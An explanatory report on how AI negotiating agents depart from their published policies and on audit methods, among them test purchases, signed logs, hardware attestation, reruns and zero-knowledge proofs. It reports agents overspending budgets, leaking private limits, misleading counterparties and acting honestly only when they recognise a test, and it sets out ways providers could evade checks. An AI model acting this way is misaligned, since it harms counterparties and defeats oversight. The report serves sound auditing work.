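| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
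| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The models went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, which is when users could least afford to overspend. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000. Even a 2% breach rate would mean about 200 breaches in 10,000 negotiations.

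GPT-4o-mini broke its budget least often, but it also closed fewer deals than most models and so had fewer opportunities to overspend. Its low rate isn't necessarily a sign of careful bargaining. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract prices from the conversations and decide whether the buyer had accepted, so any mistakes GPT-4o made could affect the figures.

Some agents stayed within budget but ignored other instructions, so checking only the spending limit would miss these failures. The buyers' agents were told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. The buyers' agents were also told to get the lowest possible price, but they bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points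 between budgets.

These models are old too, and newer tests count such breaches in different settings. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) records a critical violation whenever an agent offers or accepts a price worse than its reservation price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compares violations across cheap and expensive goods. It found that weak models bargained well only when the two sides' limits were far apart, so a deployer that tests its agent on such easy deals may learn little about how it handles hard ones. Neither study repeats Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so their results can't update the table.

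### When someone replaces the model

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but the later GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A deployer could make its agent much less cooperative by upgrading the model, even if the published policy stayed the same.

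The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size matters as well as age. Behaviour could also change during a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten, but never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. A counterparty that had dealt with both agents many times might not notice this difference until the final deal.

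Affonso's prompts did not include a policy, so the experiments measured the models' default behavior. An instruction such as "cooperate unless the other side has defected" might remove much of the difference. Defaults matter more when a policy uses broad terms such as "deal fairly" or doesn't cover the situation.

A deployer may not know that its model has changed. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that some providers may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. They also mention an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's published document. A policy's version number should therefore cover the model and its settings as well as the text. A deployer can keep an open model fixed by running it on its own computers, but if it rents a model, it has to rely on the provider to keep it fixed.

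### Four kinds of gap

An agent can depart from its published policy for several reasons, which call for different remedies: the policy is ambiguous, the model lacks the skill to follow it, someone pressures the model, or the deployer has misstated the policy.

| Gap | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | The buyer thinks "fast payment" means 30 days, but the agent applies it only to 7 | Clearer drafting |
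| Failure of skill | The agent offers a discount to nobody instead of one buyer in three | Ordinary code |
| Shift under pressure | A buyer's story of hardship persuades the agent to go below its floor | Code for fixed limits, outside tests for the rest |
| Deliberate misstatement | The deployer publishes one set of instructions and uses another | Outside checks |

If a policy is ambiguous, it may be impossible to say whether the agent broke it. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored badly on one statement in OpenAI's document, about preventing imminent harm. The statement required models to act against danger, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges therefore marked replies that explained how to perform CPR as violations, although CPR could save someone's life. Rewriting the statement would help more than retraining the models.

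Two clear rules can also contradict each other. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's document and used a language model to look for situations in which no reply could satisfy two rules of equal authority. The model found 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains an error. Under one rule, everything else should be left unchanged, but under another, the code should run.

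A seller's policy could also contradict itself if it promises both to match any rival's price and never to sell below cost. If the seller's cost is 40 and a rival charges 35, its agent must break one of the promises. The seller can fix this by stating which promise takes priority. The search by Xie and colleagues cost about $11 for each contradiction they confirmed, so a deployer could afford to check its policy before publishing it.

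A well-drafted policy also contains rules that the agent itself can obey or break. Rhodes and Singer used a panel of language models to classify obligations by whether an AI system could meet or violate them in a single action. By majority vote, 68% of the obligations in AI companies' documents qualified, but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules, which mostly bind firms. For example, a customer can apply "The agent will not invent a rival bid" to a particular message, whereas "We treat customers fairly" is a promise by the company.

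Where a rule appears in a text can matter as much as its wording. In tests on moving database code between systems, *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) found that models followed a rule 23% of the time when it appeared in a closing paragraph, 42% when the same words appeared in the main decision table, and 34% when the rule appeared in both places. Negotiating agents may respond differently, but a deployer should test the whole document the agent will read, since a rule that works in a short prompt may not work in a long one.

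Clearer wording does little when an agent lacks the skill to follow its policy. "Only accept the deal if it's within budget" is already clear, as was Foster's instruction to choose a letter with a stated probability. An ordinary program is better at calculating discounts, making random draws and blocking any price beyond the limit. A program can also check several of the rules in *TERMS-Bench* by comparing two numbers, such as the rule that a buyer may not lower its earlier offer.

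The program must control the step that makes a deal binding. Suppose a buyer's agent with a limit of $500 writes "We accept $900" in a chat. If that message forms a contract, blocking the payment afterwards is too late. The limit holds, whatever the model wrote, if no deal is binding until the program confirms it. Such a control wouldn't have stopped Zhu and colleagues' agents from overpaying within their budgets, and no simple program can check whether an agent is being honest.

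Pressure can come from the deployer as well as from the counterparty. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation tested agents in simulated workplaces where following routine instructions would break European law. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The models complied with the law in 31% of runs on average. This rose to 44% when the system prompt included an instruction to obey the law, the relevant legal text and examples of breaches, and the best model reached about 70%.

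A reader objected that the deployer was ordering an illegal act while also telling the agent to obey the law. The study therefore shows how agents may act when given conflicting instructions, not that they break the law unprompted. If a company publishes a promise of honest dealing but its sales team privately tells the agent to close deals by any means, the agent may follow the private instruction, which the customer can't see.

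The foundation also compared the agents' conduct with their makers' usage policies. Violations ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine of the 16 models broke their maker's policy in most runs. AI judges scored the runs, and most of the policies restrict what users may do rather than set out how the model will behave. Even so, the range suggests that the choice of model strongly affects how well an agent follows a rule when an instruction conflicts with it.

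Code can enforce a price floor no matter how persuasive the buyer is. Promises about honesty or fairness depend on the model's behavior, so someone should test whether it keeps them under pressure. The deployer can do some of this testing itself, but it has a reason to choose easy tests, and a customer can't tell whether it did.

Neither the policy's wording nor the agent's code can prevent a deliberate misstatement, because the deployer controls both. A seller could publish a promise never to use browsing history and then feed that history to its agent. To outsiders, the agent might seem to lack the skill to follow the policy. Errors that nearly always favour the deployer are more suspicious than errors that go both ways, but they don't prove intent. Training an agent for profit can also make it mislead the other side without being told to, as in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

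Inspectors therefore need evidence from inside the company as well as from the agent's conduct. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI about companies that develop models, distinguishes evidence of how a model behaves from evidence of the process its developer followed. For a company that deploys an agent, evidence of process could include the prompts it used, the data it supplied and a record of who changed them. GovAI leaves open whether deployers should have to publish such evidence.

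A deployer can make its policy more reliable by marking which promises are enforced by code and which depend on the model. The seller might list "never above 90" as enforced by code and "never misleads a buyer" as an instruction to the model, with outside test results beside that instruction. A buyer could then rely on the price limit and be more cautious about the promise of honesty.

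## Ways to check a policy against conduct

A buyer who deals with an agent sees only its replies. An auditor may also see the deployer's records, and some newer methods give evidence of which model and instructions produced a reply. Greater access makes departures from the policy easier to find, but it usually requires the deployer's cooperation, and some of the evidence is reliable only if the people or hardware that produced it are.

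### Test purchases and paired probes

Anyone can pose as a customer and compare the agent's replies with its policy. A single quote above a published limit proves a breach, but rare breaches take more tests to find. If an agent departs from its policy in a share *p* of its dealings, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach therefore needs

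(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If an agent breaks its published policy in 1% of cases, a tester needs at least 299 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation. An agent that can recognise a test can follow the policy until the test ends, so these trials alone can't show that it follows the policy at other times.

| How often the agent breaks its policy | Tests needed if it recognises none | If it recognises half | If it recognises nine in ten |
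|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

An agent that recognises every test can follow its published policy only when tested, and running more tests won't reveal this. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a similar risk with companies that host AI models. Outsiders can check a host most easily by turning off the model's randomness, so a dishonest host could run the proper model for requests with that setting and a cheaper one for the rest. Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary customers' accounts, varying their wording and sometimes buying something.

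The tests also have to cover the situations in which the agent might misbehave. If it invents rival bids only when a buyer mentions a competitor, 299 conversations that never mention one won't reveal this. Even if 299 well-designed tests produce no breach, that only makes a breach rate above 1% unlikely.

To check a policy that depends on chance, the tester has to count outcomes. Suppose the seller promises a one-in-three chance of a lower price after each refusal. In 300 tests, an agent that follows this policy would offer the lower price about 100 times, and 95% of the time the count would fall between about 84 and 116. An agent that made the offer one time in four would average 75, which is below that range.

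To find out whether an agent uses information its policy rules out, a tester can send pairs of requests that differ only in that information. Suppose the seller promises to ignore home addresses. If ordinary code sets the price and the two requests arrive together, one pair with different prices is strong evidence of a breach. A language model, however, may quote different prices even for identical requests. If its quotes have a standard deviation of 5, the tester needs about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 between two neighbourhoods, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 takes about 400 pairs.

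Outside tests are worse at detecting whether someone has replaced the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what an AI service ran, cites research on tests that compare a service's replies with samples from the genuine model. These tests fail if the provider uses another model for 20% of requests or fewer.

### Signed logs

A log records what the agent received, what it replied, when, and under which version of the policy. If the deployer signs each entry with a private cryptographic key, anyone can confirm that the entry came from the deployer and that nobody has changed it since.

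Auditing logs largely avoids the problem of agents recognising tests, because the agent finishes its dealings before the auditor chooses which ones to examine. A program can compare every price in the log with the published limits. Checking promises about honesty requires a person or a language model to judge each conversation, and judges make mistakes. Suppose an agent misleads buyers in 100 of 10,000 negotiations, and a judge catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the honest ones. The judge would flag 80 misleading negotiations and 198 honest ones, so someone would have to review all 278 before accusing the deployer.

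A signature doesn't make an entry true. Song points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the checker wants to detect. The deployer could also leave dealings out. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that whoever runs an agent can suppress or delay its outputs, and their method covers only the outputs that reach the checker.

If each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, an auditor who has seen an earlier version of the log can detect later deletions. The hashes don't reveal a negotiation that the deployer never logged, but a customer with a signed copy of the conversation can show that it is missing. An auditor who makes 50 test purchases and finds only 48 in the log also knows that the log is incomplete.

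Grigor and colleagues propose a method that makes it harder to invent entries. Many agents use another company's language model over an encrypted connection. A notary can certify what passed over that connection without seeing the deployer's password, so the deployer can prove that a reply came from the model company's server. The researchers built a trading agent that supplied such evidence for each decision. Certified calls usually took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. The method assumes that the model company is honest, and it can't show which model the company ran.

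*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that publishes logs without exposing customers' conversations. The operator encrypts each request and reply and posts them with a signed receipt that contains a hash of both. Anyone can challenge a result for a limited time. A committee then decrypts the exchange inside secure hardware, runs the model again and votes on whether the output is identical. The operator loses a deposit unless two thirds of the committee confirm the result.

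### Attestation by secure hardware

Even an accurate and complete log doesn't show that the published model and system prompt produced the replies. Secure hardware can provide evidence of this through attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker confirms that the key is genuine and compares the hash with the one the deployer published.

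The hash for a response policy has to cover the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the system prompt and any code that enforces price limits. If the program reads its prompt from a file that the hash doesn't cover, the deployer can rewrite the prompt without changing the attestation.

Attestation adds little overhead. Song cites tests on an Nvidia H100 chip in which the secure mode reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that nobody can extract secrets from the chip by measuring side effects such as timing. This is a lot to assume when the deployer may have the machine in its own building. The method also ties the deployer to particular chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

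### Running the model again

A checker who has the weights, the prompt and the log can run the model again and compare its output with the log. The two often don't match exactly, even when everyone is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can change with how busy the server is. Alves and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the type of chip, the software and the order of additions, so that honest runs match exactly.

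DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues developed, tolerates small differences instead. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score ℓ. Many systems then add random noise *g* to each score, multiplied by a "temperature" *T* that controls how random the output is, and choose the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a checker with the same seed gets the same noise. If the provider reports the token *t*\* but the checker's calculation favours *t̂*, the gap between them is

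δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T* *g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t*\*] + *T* *g*[*t*\*])

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which they did more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding errors tend to produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones. The checker caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

The researchers tested DiFR on three models whose weights anyone can download. It distinguished a heavily compressed version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. With one model, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

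The checker needs the model's weights, so DiFR suits open models, companies checking their own systems, and regulators with confidential access. A customer of a closed model can't use it. Someone other than the deployer should choose the seed, or the deployer should commit to it before the negotiation. Otherwise the deployer could try one seed after another until the agent refused a discount, and the checker would find nothing wrong.

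### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check a reply without seeing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the customer's prompt. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

In 2025, such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A pass normally produces one token, so zkLLM would need more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply.

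The cost of proving which model produced a response had fallen sharply by November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that its responses came from that model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
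|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | About 200 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion active for each token | About 111 tokens a second on one chip | About 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip | About 141 MB | No |

Proving a reply still takes much more work than computing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. That would be trivial in a negotiation over a supplier contract, but it could exceed the profit on a small sale, such as a bar of soap.

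The speeds in the table are for different amounts of checking. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and the system doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks every token of a reply, including the random choices, and an ordinary processor can verify the proof in 19 seconds. But about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak enough information to reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for open models.

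Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof requires exact arithmetic. In Sable, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A deployer would have to serve customers the whole-number version, because the proofs wouldn't cover replies from the original.

Lighter methods check only part of the work. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's intermediate results and later opens the ones that the checker selects. This added less than 1% to the provider's time on one model, and the checker needed no graphics chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. These methods give a weaker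 guarantee, because a partial check can miss wrong results.

### Proving randomly chosen parts

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, combines partial checking with zero-knowledge proofs. It is closer to what checking a published response policy requires, because it covers the hidden prompt as well as the weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts, sampling rule and the rounding error it allows for each operation. It then runs the model normally and records the intermediate results. Once the reply is complete, the provider commits to this record. A random draw made only after this second commitment selects which parts the provider must prove. For each part, it proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input and the committed weights, within the allowed rounding error.

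If half the computation is wrong, ten random checks will all miss the problem less than once in 1,000 times. The strictest version of FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks in each of three categories. It needs so many because the provider derives the random draw from its own record and could keep altering the record until the draw is favourable. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If the customer supplies the random number after the provider has committed, 51 checks per category are enough to keep the chance of missing such a fault below one in a million.

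The table shows the full replies that Song proved with two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The first test used a weaker chip than the others.

| Model | Checks | Proving time | Time including preparation | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, provider derives the draw | 315 | 3,752 seconds | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, customer supplies the random number | 153 | 450 seconds | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
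| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 160 seconds | 273 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The larger model took less time only because it had just six checks, too few for a strong guarantee. In a separate test with 12 checks on the smaller model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including one with compressed weights and one with an altered hidden prompt. Song has not yet proved full replies from a large closed model.

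Even with the small model, proving a reply with 153 checks took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song therefore suggests committing to every reply but proving only about 1% of them, chosen at random. By the same arithmetic as for test purchases, a provider would have to cheat on 299 replies before the audit had a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

The default tolerance is the main weakness when the system is used to check a policy. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The system is good at catching a switch to a cheaper model, because that usually affects the whole computation. But a seller that changed "60" to "70" in a 50-token message might alter only one token, or 2% of the reply. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving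 work, and still wouldn't guarantee catching this change.

A deployer could avoid the problem by having a short, ordinary program calculate the price and proving every step of it. The proof still wouldn't show that the program had received the true cost.

### Trivial weights that pass the check

A commitment fixes a model's weights but doesn't show that they are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) exploits this in systems where the provider publishes the model's structure but keeps its weights secret. A dishonest provider can advertise a large model and fill much of it with weights that do nothing useful.

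The researchers started with a model of six layers, each 512 numbers wide. To make it look deeper, they added six layers that passed their input on unchanged. To make it look wider, they duplicated the numbers in each layer and set the weights so that the copies didn't affect the result. The advertised model then had 12 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, but gave the same answers as the small one. The provider could therefore answer customers with the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

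Answering took no longer than before, whereas a genuine model of the advertised size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write a reply. Proving a reply took about as much work as it would with the genuine large model, so the provider saves most if it has to prove only a few replies. Each reply does follow from the committed weights, so the attack doesn't break the cryptography.

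Requiring proof that the weights aren't zero wouldn't stop the attack, since an attacker could find nonzero weights that do equally little. Gong and colleagues suggest difficult test questions or secure hardware, but neither gives certainty. The attack doesn't apply to open models, because a checker can compare the commitment with the public weights. Reviewers of the paper also doubted how much a provider would gain from the attack, because many customers judge a model by its answers rather than its size.

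A counterparty cares even less about the model's size, because a small model that follows the seller's policy is better for the buyer than a large one that doesn't. But the attack shows that a commitment to secret weights is no evidence of good behaviour until someone has tested the model with those weights.

### From the configuration to the policy in words

A seller can prove that a message came from the model and system prompt it committed to. This proof rules out a secret change of configuration, but it doesn't show that the configuration carries out the published policy. Suppose the seller publishes the promise "We never invent a rival bid" and commits to a model and a system prompt containing that sentence. If the model fails to follow the prompt and the agent invents a rival bid, the proof for that message would still be valid.

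Mathematical proof can show that a simple program follows its published policy. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0* that a bot that follows fixed rules can be formally verified against its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A deployer could therefore prove that its code never allows a price above 90, but not that its model never misleads a buyer.

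Checking both the configuration and the policy requires a combination of methods. Before publishing the policy, the deployer would commit to the whole configuration: the model, the prompt, the sampling rule and the code that enforces limits. An outside tester would then run that configuration through negotiations designed to test each promise. Attestation or proofs would show that the deployer hadn't supplied a better-behaved agent for the tests. About 300 independent negotiations for each promise would usually reveal a breach if the agent broke that promise at least 1% of the time.

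Once the agent was dealing with customers, attestation of every reply, or proofs for a random sample of replies, would show that the tested configuration was still in use. A program would check every logged price against the limits, and human reviewers would read a random sample of conversations for dishonesty. Comparing the log with customers' signed copies and occasional test purchases would reveal gaps in it. An inspector would also check the data the deployer fed to the agent.

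A deployer that later changed the model or the prompt would have to publish a new commitment and repeat the tests.

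## Committing to a policy without revealing it

A customer can sometimes hold a deployer to its policy without reading it. The customer may only need to know that the deployer fixed the policy beforehand, that the policy has some desirable property, and that the deal on offer follows from it. A trusted go-between who has read the policy could confirm all this. With zero-knowledge proofs, invented in 1985, the deployer can prove much of this without showing anyone the policy.

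### Goethe's sealed note

*Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes how Goethe used a secret reserve price in January 1797, when he offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the publisher Vieweg. Goethe left a sealed note of his price with a go-between named Böttiger. If Vieweg offered at least that much, he would pay the price in the note. Otherwise, Goethe would take the note back unopened. The price was 1,000 talers, three or four times the usual fee for other popular authors.

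Vieweg had reason to offer what the poem was worth to him, because his offer decided only whether he got it, not what he paid. Goethe could have earned as much by naming his price openly, but Vieweg would then have answered only yes or no. Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe wanted to find out how much he was worth to publishers. Publishers hid their sales from authors, partly because Germany had no general copyright and a known success attracted pirate editions.

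Leaving the note with a third party also made the secret price binding. If Goethe had kept it in his desk, he could have raised the price after hearing the offer. But the plan depended on Böttiger's discretion, and Böttiger wrote to Vieweg that the bid could not be less than 200 Friedrichs d'or, which were worth exactly 1,000 talers. Vieweg offered that amount. By one estimate he made 2,600 talers on the first edition, so he could probably have offered much more.

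Confidentiality agreements have the same weakness. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns in the United States, which showed its source code and client information to an investment firm that had signed such an agreement. TargetSmart later alleged in court that the investment firm represented its main competitor and had leaked the information to that competitor. A confidentiality agreement can at best bring damages after a leak, and only if the victim can prove the leak happened.

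### Replacing the go-between

Canetti and colleagues published a way to do without the go-between in 2023 and revised it in June 2026. For a seller and a buyer, it works as follows:

1. A public source generates random numbers that neither side can influence.
2. The seller publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the rules have a stated property.
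3. The buyer checks the proof and then reports how much the good is worth to them.
4. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules and the buyer's report.
5. The buyer checks the second proof.

In the main version, the seller proves that the rules are incentive compatible and that a buyer who reports truthfully never expects to lose by taking part. A buyer who has checked the proof of incentive compatibility can therefore report truthfully without having seen the rules.

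An example shows why the buyer needs this proof. Suppose the seller charges 40 for a half chance of getting the good and another 30 to make it certain. The buyer gets the half chance if half their reported value is at least 40, and certainty if that half is also at least 30. A buyer who values the good at 75 and says so gets nothing, because half of 75 is less than 40. By claiming a value of 80, the same buyer gets the good for 70 and gains 5. Canetti and colleagues prove that under such rules a buyer never gains by lying if the first price is no higher than the second, but sometimes can if it is higher. The seller can therefore prove incentive compatibility by proving that the first hidden price is no higher than the second.

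### A hidden price of 70

With a single fixed price, no buyer can gain by lying, so the seller only needs to commit to the price and prove that it kept to it. Suppose the seller whose good costs 40 commits to a price of 70, and everyone knows the price is a whole number from 0 to 127. The seller writes 70 as seven binary digits and publishes a code for each digit.

The codes use two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and a kind of arithmetic in which a computer can easily raise a number to a power but cannot feasibly work out which power gave a particular result. For each digit, the seller picks a secret random exponent *r* and publishes

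*g*ʳ if the digit is 0, or *h*ʳ if the digit is 1

Both kinds of code look like random numbers, so the buyer can't tell them apart. The seller could pass off a 0 as a 1 only by finding another exponent that turns *h* into the same code, which is the problem computers can't feasibly solve. Neither side may choose *g* and *h*, because a seller who had made *h* a known power of *g* could switch digits.

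If the buyer reports a value of 80, the seller reveals its exponents. The buyer uses them to confirm that the price was 70, and pays it. If the buyer reports 60, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 61 without revealing it.

| Value of the digit | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden price (70) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number to reach (61) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

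For every 1 in the bottom row, the seller proves that the price has a 1 either in the same column or in an earlier column where 61 has a 0. The first binary digit of 70 alone meets all five conditions. The buyer can't tell which digit meets them, because the seller proves that it knows the exponent behind at least one code in each set without revealing which one. The buyer learns only that the price is above 60.

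The method also works for auctions with a hidden reserve price. If the reserve is 70 and the two highest bids are 90 and 80, the winner pays 80. The seller proves that the reserve was no higher than 80 without revealing it.

### What the proofs guarantee

Canetti and colleagues set two main requirements, which they call committing and hiding. Both allow a small chance of failure, ε, and assume that a cheater can perform at most *B* computing steps, where *B* is very large.

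The committing requirement is that the seller must in effect have fixed some rule *M*, with the stated property, before the buyer reports. If *t* is the buyer's report, then however the seller tries to cheat,

Pr(both proofs pass and the outcome is not *M*(*t*)) ≤ ε

The hiding requirement concerns any two rules that have the stated property and give the same outcome for the buyer's report. Suppose a program examines everything the seller has published and guesses which of the two rules the seller is using. Let *q*₁ be the probability that it answers "the first" when the seller is using the first rule, and *q*₂ the probability that it gives that answer when the seller is using the second. Then

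|*q*₁ − *q*₂| ≤ ε

For example, a buyer who reports 60 can't tell whether the seller chose a price of 70 or 90, because both prices exclude that buyer. Before reporting, the buyer can't tell apart any two rules with the stated property, even if their outcomes differ.

The main theorem is that a protocol meeting both requirements exists for every choice of *B* and ε, provided that certain computing problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The theorem also guarantees that the computation honest users must do grows more slowly than any fixed power of *B* or 1/ε, so a modest amount of it protects them against a cheater with far more computing power.

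Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Canetti and colleagues list four sets of assumptions, any one of which would be enough, including the one behind RSA encryption. The hidden-price example assumes that exponents are hard to find, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them. A seller with such a computer could change the price after hearing the buyer's report. A buyer with one still couldn't read the price from the codes, because any code could stand for either digit.

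The proofs also can't force the seller to finish the deal. A seller that receives a report of 95 might stop there and offer the good again with a hidden price of 90. The buyer would notice the missing proof, but any penalty would have to come from a contract, a law or a forfeited deposit.

### Why a hash opened later is weaker

A seller could instead publish a hash of its policy and reveal the policy after the deal. If the policy is a price from 0 to 127, a buyer can hash all 128 possibilities and see which one matches. The seller can prevent this by adding long random text to the policy before hashing it, but the method has other weaknesses.

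When the buyer has to report a value, they cannot tell from the hash of the seller's policy what the policy contains. It might be to charge every buyer 5 less than the value they report. To show afterwards that it followed the policy, the seller must reveal all of it, including parts that did not affect this deal.

The seller might also refuse to reveal the policy, or might have published the hash of a meaningless text. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that an authority could then assume the worst, much as US courts can when a party destroys evidence. But the authority still wouldn't know what the policy was. Kroll and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs to avoid this problem.

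### One rule for everyone

Kroll and colleagues focused mainly on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a visa or a tax audit. They wanted an organisation to be able to show that it had applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. It would publish a commitment to the rule well before making any decisions. In each case, it would then commit to the data it used and the decision it reached, and prove that the rule produces that decision from that data. Anyone could check that the commitment to the rule was the same every time.

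Their main example is the lottery that the United States uses to grant permanent residence to about 50,000 immigrants a year. Some applicants suspect that the US government picks favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they secretly helped that government. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results.

Publishing the lottery's source code wouldn't settle these doubts, because the program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can rerun it and get the same winners. Publishing the applications would violate the applicants' privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to the software and the applications, and generate its random numbers from a starting value it can't control, such as one that includes numbers drawn at a public ceremony. They acknowledge that proving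 officials hadn't added fake applications would still be difficult.

A seller could use the same method to show that every customer's price came from one rule. This would expose a seller that secretly wrote a harsher rule for one customer, but not a seller whose rule adds 20 to the price for everyone in a certain district, because that seller would still be applying one rule to every customer.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that consistent rules can be bad ones. They suggest that an organisation could also prove that its rule never uses certain information, or that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender were different. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. For example, a seller could prove that its rule ignores age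 and still charge more for telephone orders, which older customers might be more likely to place.

### Filing the policy with a regulator or escrow agent

A deployer can also give its policy to a regulator, or to an escrow agent who releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Both options are simpler than zero-knowledge proofs, and a regulator can judge whether the policy is acceptable. Canetti and colleagues concede that somebody may have to read the rules to judge whether they respect the spirit of a law. For example, a regulator reading the policy might notice that a seller charges more to people who need the good urgently, even if nobody had thought to require a proof about urgency.

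| Arrangement | Who can read the policy at first | What a customer can check without help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | The terms, and whether a price fits them | Rivals and counterparties can exploit the policy |
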